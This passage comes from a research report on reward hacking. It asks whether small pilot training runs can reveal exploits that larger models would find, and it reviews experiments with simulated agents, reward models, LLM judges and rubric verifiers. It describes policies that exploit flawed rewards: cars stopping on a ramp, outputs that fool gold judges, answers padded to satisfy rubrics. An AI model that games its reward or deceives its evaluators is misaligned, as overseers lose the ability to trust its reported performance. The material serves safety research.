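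Suppose an exploit's rate starts at 1 in 10 million and doubles every ten steps. The pilot then has an 83% chance of producing no exploit, although the rate reaches 1 in 10,000 by step 100. If the doubling continued, the rate would be about 1 in 10 by step 200. The rate can rise before the policy has ever sampled the exploit, because updates that reinforce one behaviour also change the probabilities of related ones. Beigi and colleagues found signs of such a build-up when they probed their coding model directly for precursors of hacking. The resulting score rose about 40 steps before the hack rate did, and a higher score predicted more hacking later, even among checkpoints that still hacked rarely.

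All 12,800 rollouts also come from a single training run. Deng and colleagues found that repeated runs with the same settings can begin exploiting at quite different steps. When they used five runs to estimate the median onset of five others with identical settings, the error averaged about 24%. A developer who wants to know how often a set-up leads to exploitation within 100 steps has to count runs, so one clean pilot is a sample of one. At 95% confidence, it rules out only set-ups that lead to exploitation in more than 95% of runs. Ten clean pilots with different random seeds would lower that threshold to about 26% of runs.

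### Why the bound does not transfer to a larger model

Even a corrected bound on the exploit rate p applies only to the policy that produced the rollouts. A larger model can have a different p, and it can be high even for an exploit that the small model lacks the skill to carry out. The small model's p for that exploit is 0, so no number of pilot rollouts would reveal the risk.

Kaur proves a general version of this for test prompts and real-world prompts. A clean result on one distribution puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, because all the failures may occur on prompts that almost never appear in the first distribution but make up almost all of the second. The same argument applies to the rollouts of two policies.

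Applying the bound to the larger model requires an assumption about how the two models' exploit rates are related. For example, a developer might assume that the larger model's rate is at most c times the smaller one's. The bound for the larger model would then be c × 0.023%, which exceeds 100% and rules nothing out once c is above about 4,300. A pilot on one model can't measure c. Researchers who fit curves to exploit rates across several model sizes are in effect trying to estimate it.

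Exploit rates can differ a lot between closely related models. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* cites a tool-use benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* treats this as suggestive evidence from one model family.

For *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI built a set of about 750 coding problems called djinn, with 26 types of deliberately exploitable verifier and hints in the problem text. It then trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems in many ways. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. A developer who had used these models as pilots could have concluded that the broken verifiers were sound.

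EleutherAI next fine-tuned several models on examples of some exploit types and tested them on others. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new exploits when the prompt asked for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen fell below 5%. p depends on both how many exploits a model can find and how often it uses them unprompted. The smaller model had the higher unprompted rate, so model size alone doesn't predict which model will exploit more often.

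### Estimating rates too low to count

If plain sampling needs too many rollouts, a developer can use importance sampling, which samples where exploits are more common and then corrects for the bias. The developer draws each sample from a proposal distribution q instead of the model's own distribution p, and weights each exploit by p/q, so an exploit that q made a thousand times more likely counts a thousandth as much.

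Kim and colleagues used this idea for their maths problems. Their procedure shifts sampling towards inputs that have already caused failures, and in the best case it needed 156 times fewer samples than uniform sampling. But it doesn't change the distribution when a round of sampling turns up no failures, so a clean pilot gives it no basis for shifting the sampling.

In a later experiment, EleutherAI tried to get round this by starting the model's reasoning for it. The researchers first made a donor, a copy of GPT-OSS 20B fine-tuned on coding problems paired with exploiting solutions and no reasoning in between. When the donor was then allowed to reason, it often wrote about how to trick the verifier. They took the first few words of that reasoning, let the model under study continue from there, and recorded whether it produced an exploit. The estimate for one problem is

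(1/m) × Σ Eᵢ × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

where m is the number of attempts, yᵢ is the opening used in attempt i, Eᵢ is 1 if the attempt ended in an exploit and 0 otherwise, and p(yᵢ) and q(yᵢ) are the probabilities that the studied model and the donor give to that opening. Suppose the donor writes a certain opening once in 10 attempts, the studied model would write it once in a million, and half of the continuations exploit. The weight is then 1 in 100,000, and this opening adds 1 in 2 million to the estimate. A few dozen samples would be enough to measure a route that plain sampling would need millions of rollouts to find.

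The openings must be ones the studied model might plausibly write. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models (2024)* used gradients to choose its samples, but its rare event was a single output token. An exploit is a whole program at the end of a chain of reasoning, so EleutherAI used a donor. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the donor led to exploits in 4.1% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for openings that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on request. The studied model also assigned higher probability to the donor's openings.

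EleutherAI fine-tuned the studied model on 14 types of exploit, saved checkpoints along the way and tested it on 10 other types. It compared the estimates with the rates from direct sampling:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Rate from direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

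The first estimate is about 100,000 times too low. It would predict 0.03 exploits in a full run of 10 million rollouts, while the directly measured rate predicts 2,900. The estimates were close to correct only when exploits were common enough to count. Some of the later estimates exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability, because the weights are so noisy.

The formula is right on average if the donor could write every opening the studied model could, but in practice the donor rarely wrote the openings that most often preceded real exploits. Early exploits looked accidental, with ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploiting code, while the donor's openings led towards deliberate exploits. Direct sampling found 56 exploits at checkpoint 15, and in 62.5% of them the reasoning contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". At checkpoint 44, the share was 16.7%.

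The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which exploit types would later pass a 10% rate, and the 6 that did all ranked above the 10 that didn't. However, 8 of those 10 came from control models trained on unrelated data, which makes the task much easier than predicting the outcome of a single run. The training also used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. And the donor needs examples of the exploits, so a developer can't use it to estimate the rate of an exploit that nobody has thought of.

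### One exploit against none

Suppose a developer considers it equally likely that a reward has no exploit and that it has one that occurs in 1 in 100,000 rollouts. A pilot of 12,800 rollouts with no observed exploit would be 88% likely if the exploit existed and certain if it didn't, so this result lowers the probability of an exploit only from 50% to 47%. If the pilot instead shows an apparent exploit, and a false alarm had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing inspection, the probability rises above 99%.

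The inspection matters because many of the recorded hacks in EleutherAI's reinforcement learning runs were honest attempts with bugs that weak tests missed. These cases also revealed a flaw in the reward, though not the one the researchers had planted.

Kaur shows that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure when the question is how often a model fails. With 520 independent prompts and a choice between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. A single failure also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because about five failures would be expected at the higher rate. When the question is whether a model can fail at all, Kaur finds that one reproduced failure is nearly decisive, while a clean result barely changes the odds if the failure is rare enough. Whether a reward is sound is a question of the second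 kind, because one exploit proves the flaw and training can make a rare exploit common.

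## Experiments with simulated agents of different sizes

Researchers have to train both a small and a large policy to find out whether the larger one will exploit a reward that the smaller one does not. Trial-and-error reward design usually doesn't include that comparison. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight teams that explained how they chose rewards for self-driving cars had written a weighted sum of several terms and adjusted it by trial and error until the trained policy looked satisfactory. The paper adds that no research seemed to have examined the consequences of designing rewards this way.

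Pan and colleagues were the first to vary capability systematically. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments and trained policies of different sizes on each proxy. They also measured a true reward for each case but didn't train on it.

### Four environments and nine proxies

The traffic simulator has two road layouts. One is a highway with an on-ramp, and the other is a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving. The policy sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars and observes only those cars and their immediate neighbours.

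In the COVID simulator, the policy sees daily test results but not the true number of infections. Each day it tightens, loosens or keeps the social distancing rules, which have five levels. The glucose simulator models a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the policy chooses an insulin dose every five minutes based on the last four hours of glucose readings and doses. The last environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

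Pan and colleagues sorted the flaws in their proxies into three types. A misweighted proxy contains the right terms in the wrong proportions. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity to capture the intended concept, such as average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with a scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a period.

| Environment | Intended goal | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did true reward fall with size? | Phase transition? |
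|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Uses speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Low health, economic and political costs | Penalizes health costs too little | Misweighting | No | No |
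| COVID | Same | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points with smooth movement | Penalizes movement too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Points | Penalizes shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Low treatment cost | Measures health risk instead | Ontological | Yes | No |

For each proxy, Pan and colleagues widened and deepened the policy and critic networks together, increasing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. True reward fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases. In four of these, it fell in a phase transition, a sharp drop that came with a change in behaviour. True reward fell for one of the four misweighted proxies and three of the four ontological ones, but nine cases are too few to rank the types by danger.

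### What the larger policies did

In the on-ramp traffic case, the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on commute time. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the cars on the highway a little. Large networks stopped the autonomous cars on the ramp so that they never merged.

Stopping cars on the ramp can raise the proxy, average speed, even though it lengthens commutes. As a made-up example, suppose 20 highway cars slow to 20 metres per second to let two ramp cars join them, so all 22 cars average 20. If the two ramp cars stop instead and the others speed up to 25, the average rises to about 22.7, although two cars never arrive. Each stopped car adds only a single zero to the average speed, while its commute time keeps growing for as long as it stands still.

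The COVID proxy included health and economic costs but left out political cost. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than smaller ones, before an outbreak was obvious. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger networks did better on everything the proxy measured. But the true reward fell sharply because it also penalized restrictions that the public would see little reason for.

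In the glucose case, the proxy measured the patient's health risk. The true reward was the expected cost of treatment, including emergency visits, to a patient who couldn't easily afford it. Larger networks lowered the risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented, so the total cost rose.

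These cases resemble the two mechanisms from the theory. Blocking the ramp is a different strategy from merging, so its sudden appearance looks like discovery. The glucose case looks like gradual divergence because the networks moved further along a trade-off between risk and insulin, and the true reward fell without a phase transition.

Plotting true reward against network size and extending the line might have predicted the large decline with the glucose proxy, because a smaller decline was already visible. In the traffic and COVID cases, the smaller networks' results gave little sign of the drop. Pan and colleagues therefore warn that extrapolating visible trends can't catch every case of reward hacking. They proposed a task for testing detectors of aberrant policies, and Deng and colleagues have since reported some success in predicting how the onset of reward hacking shifts with model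 size.

With one Riverraid proxy, larger networks increased both the proxy reward and the true reward, which was the game score, so greater capability didn't produce hacking. The proxy rewarded a "pacifist" run, in which the plane survived as long as possible and shot as little as possible. The two rewards look opposed because shooting enemies earns points, but the larger networks, which did shoot less, also flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints.

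Some agents still earned a high pacifist reward without playing, by exploiting a bug that held the plane in place at the start of the level while the simulation continued. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates exploits of a flawed reward from exploits of an environment that allows things its designers never intended, though it calls the boundary fuzzy. The halted plane is mainly an exploit of the environment, so fixing the bug would be a more natural repair than changing the shooting penalty. It also shows that individual policies can exploit the reward even when the trend across sizes is healthy.

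### Training steps, finer actions and better observations

Larger networks don't always produce more capable policies, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore tested three other ways of adding optimization power.

The experiment on training steps used Riverraid with a proxy reward that penalized movement too little. The true reward rose with the proxy at first, then fell as training continued. Making the network larger had not lowered the true reward with this proxy, so a developer who varied only size would have missed the drop. In a better-known case, OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned to exploit their simulator's physics late in training.

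To vary action resolution, they rounded each acceleration in the traffic simulator to the nearest multiple of ε and kept the network size fixed. A smaller ε lets the policy control its cars more precisely. As ε shrank, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot illustrates the same possibility in theory, because its rewards become hackable once the robot can clean a room part of the time.

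To study observation quality, the researchers raised the rate of random testing in the COVID simulator, which gave the policy a better picture of infections. The policy then earned about the same proxy reward and slightly less true reward. In this experiment and the one on action resolution, the proxy reward did not reveal the drop in true reward. A pilot with coarser controls or noisier inputs than the full run could match the full run's proxy reward and still have a higher true reward.

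### Why a correlation check misleads

If hacking happens only when the proxy is badly chosen, a pilot might screen out such proxies by checking whether the proxy and true rewards rise and fall together. Pan and colleagues tested this idea. They took one checkpoint from the first 1% of training and another from the point where proxy reward was highest. For each, they ran 30 rollouts and calculated the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between proxy and true reward.

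The early correlation was often clearly positive for proxies that policies later hacked. It was lower at the trained checkpoint but usually still high. Among the cases tested, only the traffic proxy that replaced commute time with speed had a negative correlation. A developer who rejected proxies with negative correlations would have caught that one but accepted others that also led to a fall in true reward.

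A correlation reflects whatever happens to vary among the rollouts that the developer measures. In the COVID case, the two rewards share their health and economic terms and differ in political cost. Suppose the true reward is the proxy minus a political cost that varies independently and has half the proxy's standard deviation. The correlation is then

1 / √(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 0.89

This offers little reassurance, because it only means that political cost varied less than the other terms while the policy was barely trained. Further training could still raise political cost by a large amount to improve the other terms.

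Thirty rollouts also give an imprecise estimate. A measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.73, assuming normally distributed rewards. More rollouts would narrow the interval, but they would still come from the same early policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this weakness. The definition starts from a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour, such as human driving in the traffic simulator. A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs if optimizing such a proxy yields less true reward than the base policy.

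They also prove how much a correlation r can guarantee:

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The gains are relative to the base policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under the base policy. The last term contains the chi-squared divergence, χ², which measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the base policy's. The guarantee weakens as this distance grows, even if r is high.

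Suppose r is 0.9 and training moves the policy entirely into situations that make up 1% of the base policy's experience, without changing their relative frequencies. Then χ² is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. The average proxy reward must rise by more than 4.3 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any gain in true reward. If the base policy never visits the new situations, the theorem gives no guarantee. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so we could learn almost nothing from their driving data about a policy that does.

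Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation for speed and commute time, while Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive one when the cars drove like humans. The measurements differ, since Pan and colleagues compared whole rollouts and Laidlaw and colleagues compared individual situations and actions. Still, the correlation depends on the policy that generates the data, so a high correlation in a pilot may not hold under a different policy.

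### What later experiments confirm

Laidlaw and colleagues retrained policies in three of the four environments, using five random seeds for each set-up. The median true rewards were as follows, with higher (less negative) numbers being better:

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, in thousands | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
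| Glucose, in thousands | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

In all three, optimizing the proxy left the policy performing far worse than when it started, although better behaviour was available. Laidlaw and colleagues then added a penalty for moving away from the base policy's mix of situations and actions. When the penalty was well tuned, the trained policy earned more true reward than the base policy in every environment, including a small gridworld and a language-model task. This supports their explanation that the damage came from behaviour outside the range where the proxy was a good guide.

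Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the roles in the original glucose study, making patient health the true reward and using a proxy that rewarded saving money on insulin, so their result is not a direct replication. The reversal exposes a weakness in the original case. The larger networks were hacking only if cost is accepted as the goal, and many people would consider lower health risk worth the extra insulin.

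*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) also used the environments as a benchmark and found that the proxies could produce highly suboptimal policies. Its method learns corrections to the reward from judgements about pairs of rollouts. Correcting only a few transitions (single steps from one state to the next) may be enough to restore optimal behaviour. Errors in so few transitions might barely change a correlation measured over thousands of others.

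Both studies compared remedies, and neither repeated the comparison of network sizes. They therefore confirm that the proxies are hackable, but not the thresholds at which larger networks began to hack.

Experiments that vary the task offer some indirect support for thresholds. *MONA* (2025) used a gridworld in which an agent should push a box into a hole but can earn more reward by first blocking a camera. It varied the number of boxes needed to block the camera, from one to three, and the optimization horizon, which is the number of future steps whose rewards count when the agent chooses an action. Harder exploits appeared only at longer horizons. Enlarging the grid changed little, probably because it lengthened both the intended task and the exploit. A threshold can therefore depend on how much harder the exploit is than the intended task, not only on the exploit's absolute difficulty.

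*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) varied the size of the simulated computer network that trained agents had to defend, from 2 to 50 machines. As the network grew, the differences between reward functions widened in both performance and risk. A pilot on a small network would have understated how much the choice of reward mattered, even if the policy stayed the same size.

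### How far the results carry

The five falls in nine cases are not an estimate of how often developers' rewards fail, because Pan and colleagues chose the environments and wrote the proxies to study misspecification. They also decided what counted as true reward, and a different choice of goals could change the number, as the glucose case shows. The results do establish that hacking can increase with agent size and that the change can be abrupt.

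The exact position of each threshold is less certain, because a sharp drop between two tested networks shows only that behaviour changed somewhere between those sizes. The sizes spanned several orders of magnitude, so a drop that looks abrupt on a plot could occur over a large increase in parameters.

The experiment also doesn't show what the additional parameters contributed. Stopping a car is a simple action, so even a small network might represent a policy that blocks the ramp. It might fail to learn that policy because it can't distinguish the ramp from the highway well enough, or because training settles on merging before finding the exploit. The critic grew along with the policy's network, so better predictions of reward might also have helped the larger policies find the exploit.

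More generally, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that training may not find every policy a model can represent. Parameter count doesn't measure how well training searches or how skilled the trained policy is.

The simulated agents also had small networks and had to learn each task by trial and error. A language model starts reinforcement learning with knowledge from its earlier training, possibly including how people cheat on similar tasks, so size may affect its behaviour differently. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to satisfy lists of criteria for medical answers, as judged by a weak language model. A panel of stronger models rated the larger models' answers as better. But the panel also rejected a growing share of the criteria that the weak judge newly credited during training,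 and this share grew at a similar rate in all three sizes.

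## Experiments with learned reward models and model judges

The main evidence that a small run can predict a larger one comes from experiments in which the reward is a neural network. A reward model or a language model acting as judge can score any text, and its errors tend to be small and spread across many answers rather than concentrated in a single loophole. Measuring those errors requires a true reward, and having people rate every run's output would cost too much.

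### A reward model in place of people

In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided that cost by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had six billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which trained language models on human preferences. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and used the gold model only to measure the result.

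The average gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Results on single questions were much noisier. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the smallest samples produced poor answers, and the proxy scored "A sponge" highest out of 10 answers. The proxy's highest-scoring answer out of 100 was about a tornado. The proxy scored it far above the sponge, but the gold model scored it far below. Out of 30,000, the proxy scored a pothole highest, and the gold model scored that slightly above the sponge. Someone reading a few transcripts could easily have missed the trend.

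Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to each optimization method. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward is

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α governs the early gains and β the losses that build up later. The constants differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and loses all its gains at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues note that the second formula probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

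Under the best-of-n formula, returns shrink from the start, so early measurements can be used to predict the peak. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. By n = 20, the gold reward has risen to 1.02 and its slope has dropped from 1 to 0.43. A developer who fitted the formula to accurate measurements up to that point would forecast a peak of 1.25 near n = 1,400 and a decline to 1.16 by n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula before they had data beyond n = 1,000, and it predicted the gold reward well when they later sampled up to n = 60,000. This extrapolation was shorter than it appears, because d grew only from about 2.4 to 3.2. Their test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker. A fit to the early part of each curve predicted the later part, but they had already seen the later part when they chose the formula.

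They also found that the constants change smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, so they could predict the peak gold reward for different sizes. But they couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. A developer who wants to use these curves therefore has to measure something close to the true reward at several points in the pilot.

### The same peak at two policy sizes

Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy to see whether the larger policy would exploit the reward more. The 6B policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. For both policies, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. In this setting, a developer could have used the smaller policy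 to find out how far to optimize the larger one.

The researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimize faster. Their tentative explanation draws on work that treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as Bayesian inference. The initial policy is the prior, and the reward raises or lowers the probability of each answer, as in the earlier calculation with λ. A larger policy is a better prior because it imitates the human demonstrations more accurately, but the reward reweights its answers in the same way. If this is right, size should still matter when a larger model starts with an appreciable probability of writing an exploit that a smaller one would almost never write.

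That condition may partly explain the contrast with simulated agents, where some rewards produced phase transitions as the networks grew. Blocking a highway ramp is a distinct strategy that a small network may not find. A 12-million-parameter reward model overrates many kinds of fluent but wrong answers, and a 1.2B policy can already write them, so a more capable policy would gain few new ways to exploit the reward model.

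Gao and colleagues also tested a far narrower range of sizes than Pan and colleagues did, with two language models only a factor of five apart. A threshold could lie below both sizes or above both, or there could be none, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more sizes might reveal a trend.

Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence, while Pan and colleagues compared agents after training. Comparing at equal KL removes any difference in how fast two policies move. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the larger policy moved less per training step, and true reward peaked at matching KL for both policies. But a full run usually also lasts longer than the pilot, so it can still go past that peak.

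Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating their results to much stronger systems. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and expected that the scaling laws might break down once models could. Their gold model also had the same architecture as the proxies, so they may have shared errors that people would have noticed.

### When the smaller model fails sooner

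A small pilot can also make a method look worse than it would be at full size. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other, measured against the starting policy.

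They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point. In place of the true reward, they used GPT-4's comparisons of the summaries with reference summaries. The 1B model moved much further from its starting policy under the same constraint, and its win rate began to fall almost at once. The 6.9B model was less prone to this, and with one of the three methods it showed little or no overoptimization.

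Answer length may help explain the difference. In these methods, the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy acts as an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in this reward could be explained by length alone. Length explained much more of it for the weaker models, and also more when the constraint was tight. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features of the preference data, which then mislead it on unfamiliar text. Correcting for length did not fix the problem, so length was not the only such feature.

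In this experiment the policy is also the reward model, so enlarging it improves both at once. Gao and colleagues had already found that larger reward models hold up better under optimization, so the experiment doesn't contradict their result on policy size. These methods also learn from a fixed set of answers and never reward the policy for something new it tried, so the experiment couldn't have shown a larger model discovering an exploit.

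The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted them about equally well, so the hump shape has more support than the exact formula.

### How far the preference data can support optimization

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain in true reward over the starting policy can't exceed

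σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K comes from how hard selection is. Picking the best of n normal draws gains at most about σ√(2 log n) and uses roughly log n nats. The part with M comes from limited information. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and on average the policy can't do better than if it knew which of those was best. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that reaches the bound up to a constant factor. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the relevant data. With p equal to 1, going from 100,000 comparisons to 10 million adds only about 4.6 nats to the budget and raises the possible gain by less than a fifth.

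A pilot that uses the same reward model as the full run can give false reassurance. Its gains can be real if it stays within the range that the data supports, but a longer run can still exploit the reward model's errors as its KL divergence from the initial policy grows. More comparisons would help, but the pilot's rising curve gives no reason to collect them.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The predicted growth with √(log M) explained between 97% and 99% of the variation and fitted better than linear or square-root growth. All the answers came from a single 4B reference policy, and the researchers selected or reweighted its answers without training a new policy. The law can guide decisions about data, but this experiment didn't test it on policies of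 different sizes. Its independence assumption also rules out a family of related exploits that a policy could learn as a general trick.

### Policy size against judges that reason

More recent experiments replace the reward model with a language model that compares two answers. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At each step the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, a judge picked one, and a version of DPO updated the policy based on the choice. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. A 32B gold model, trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, rated the results.

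With the reasoning judges, the 8B policy's gold rating peaked at about step 130 and the 4B policy's at about step 320. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of the recorded runs, which lasted about 460 steps. A 300-step pilot with a 0.6B policy could have ended with the gold rating still rising, even though the 8B policy's rating had peaked much earlier.

This result and the matching peaks of 2022 could both be true, because Raychev and colleagues compared the policies by training step. Their larger policies would have reached a similar KL divergence sooner if they moved further per step. A safe number of steps may therefore not carry over between policy sizes, even if a safe KL divergence does.

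The length of the run also changed which judge looked better. A 4B policy trained with a specially trained 4B reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803, on a scale like chess ratings, but fell to 501 by step 460. With the same judge before its special training, the policy never rose as high but stood at 542 at that step, so a short pilot would have favoured the judge that did worse in the longer run.

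Accuracy on a fixed test set also did not predict which judge would produce the best policy. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories, but the verdict-only judges produced the better peak policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The gold model was itself a verdict-only judge from the same model family, which may have favored the verdict-only judges, and a small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference in results.

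*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found nearly the reverse. With judges that didn't reason, proxy reward rose while gold reward fell, which is the familiar pattern, but reasoning judges led to policies that the gold judge rated highly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiers, explains that those ratings are hard to trust because the policies' outputs had fooled the gold judge too. Those outputs won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Every experiment with a gold model is open to this problem, and a larger policy might be better at fooling both judges. The proxy and gold rewards would then rise together, as they do in a healthy run.

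### Weak and strong verifiers

Giving a judge a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, is one way to make it harder to fool. A language model, called the verifier, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. On the starting policy's medical answers, the weak verifier agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of the criteria and the strong one on 92%.

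The study then took the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the last checkpoint and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. For a 7B policy trained with the weak verifier, that share grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects and showed no upward trend. The two verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

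Verifier quality therefore mattered much more than the policy's size. In the earlier 14B and 32B runs, which used the same weak verifier, the share also rose by about 25 percentage points. If the danger depended mainly on how capable the policy was relative to the verifier, the share should have risen more for the 32B policy. Here, a 7B pilot would have shown roughly how large the problem would be in the bigger models. The timing was less consistent, with the panel's score peaking at step 250 for the 7B policy, step 200 for the 14B and step 400, the last checkpoint, for the 32B. Each set-up had only one training run, so chance may account for some of this.

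The study also describes a warning sign that can be measured without the panel. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the criteria without being shown them. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

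A strong verifier can't compensate for a bad rubric, however. After a policy was trained on medical questions with the strong verifier, judges with the rubric preferred it to the original policy on 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, so the policy learned to write longer, more complete answers that were less accurate and less relevant. A pilot that checks the verifier against a better model using the same rubric would miss this problem at any scale.

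### Planted biases and the time to find them

None of these experiments controlled what was wrong with the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, an environment in which the researchers plant the flaw themselves. One judge scores the answer against a rubric. A second judge checks for a chosen feature, such as certain words or praise of the answer itself, and adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds that feature. The rubric score serves as the true reward, and the rubric score plus any bonus serves as the proxy.

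The researchers trained a 4B policy with four biases on each of two datasets, instruction-following tasks and medical questions. They counted onset only when both the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature passed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Early odds ratio |
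|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Rigid format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

In the other two runs, as mentioned earlier, the policy never exploited the bias. All eight rewards had a flaw of the same size, but a 100-step pilot would have reached the onset of exploitation in only two of the eight runs.

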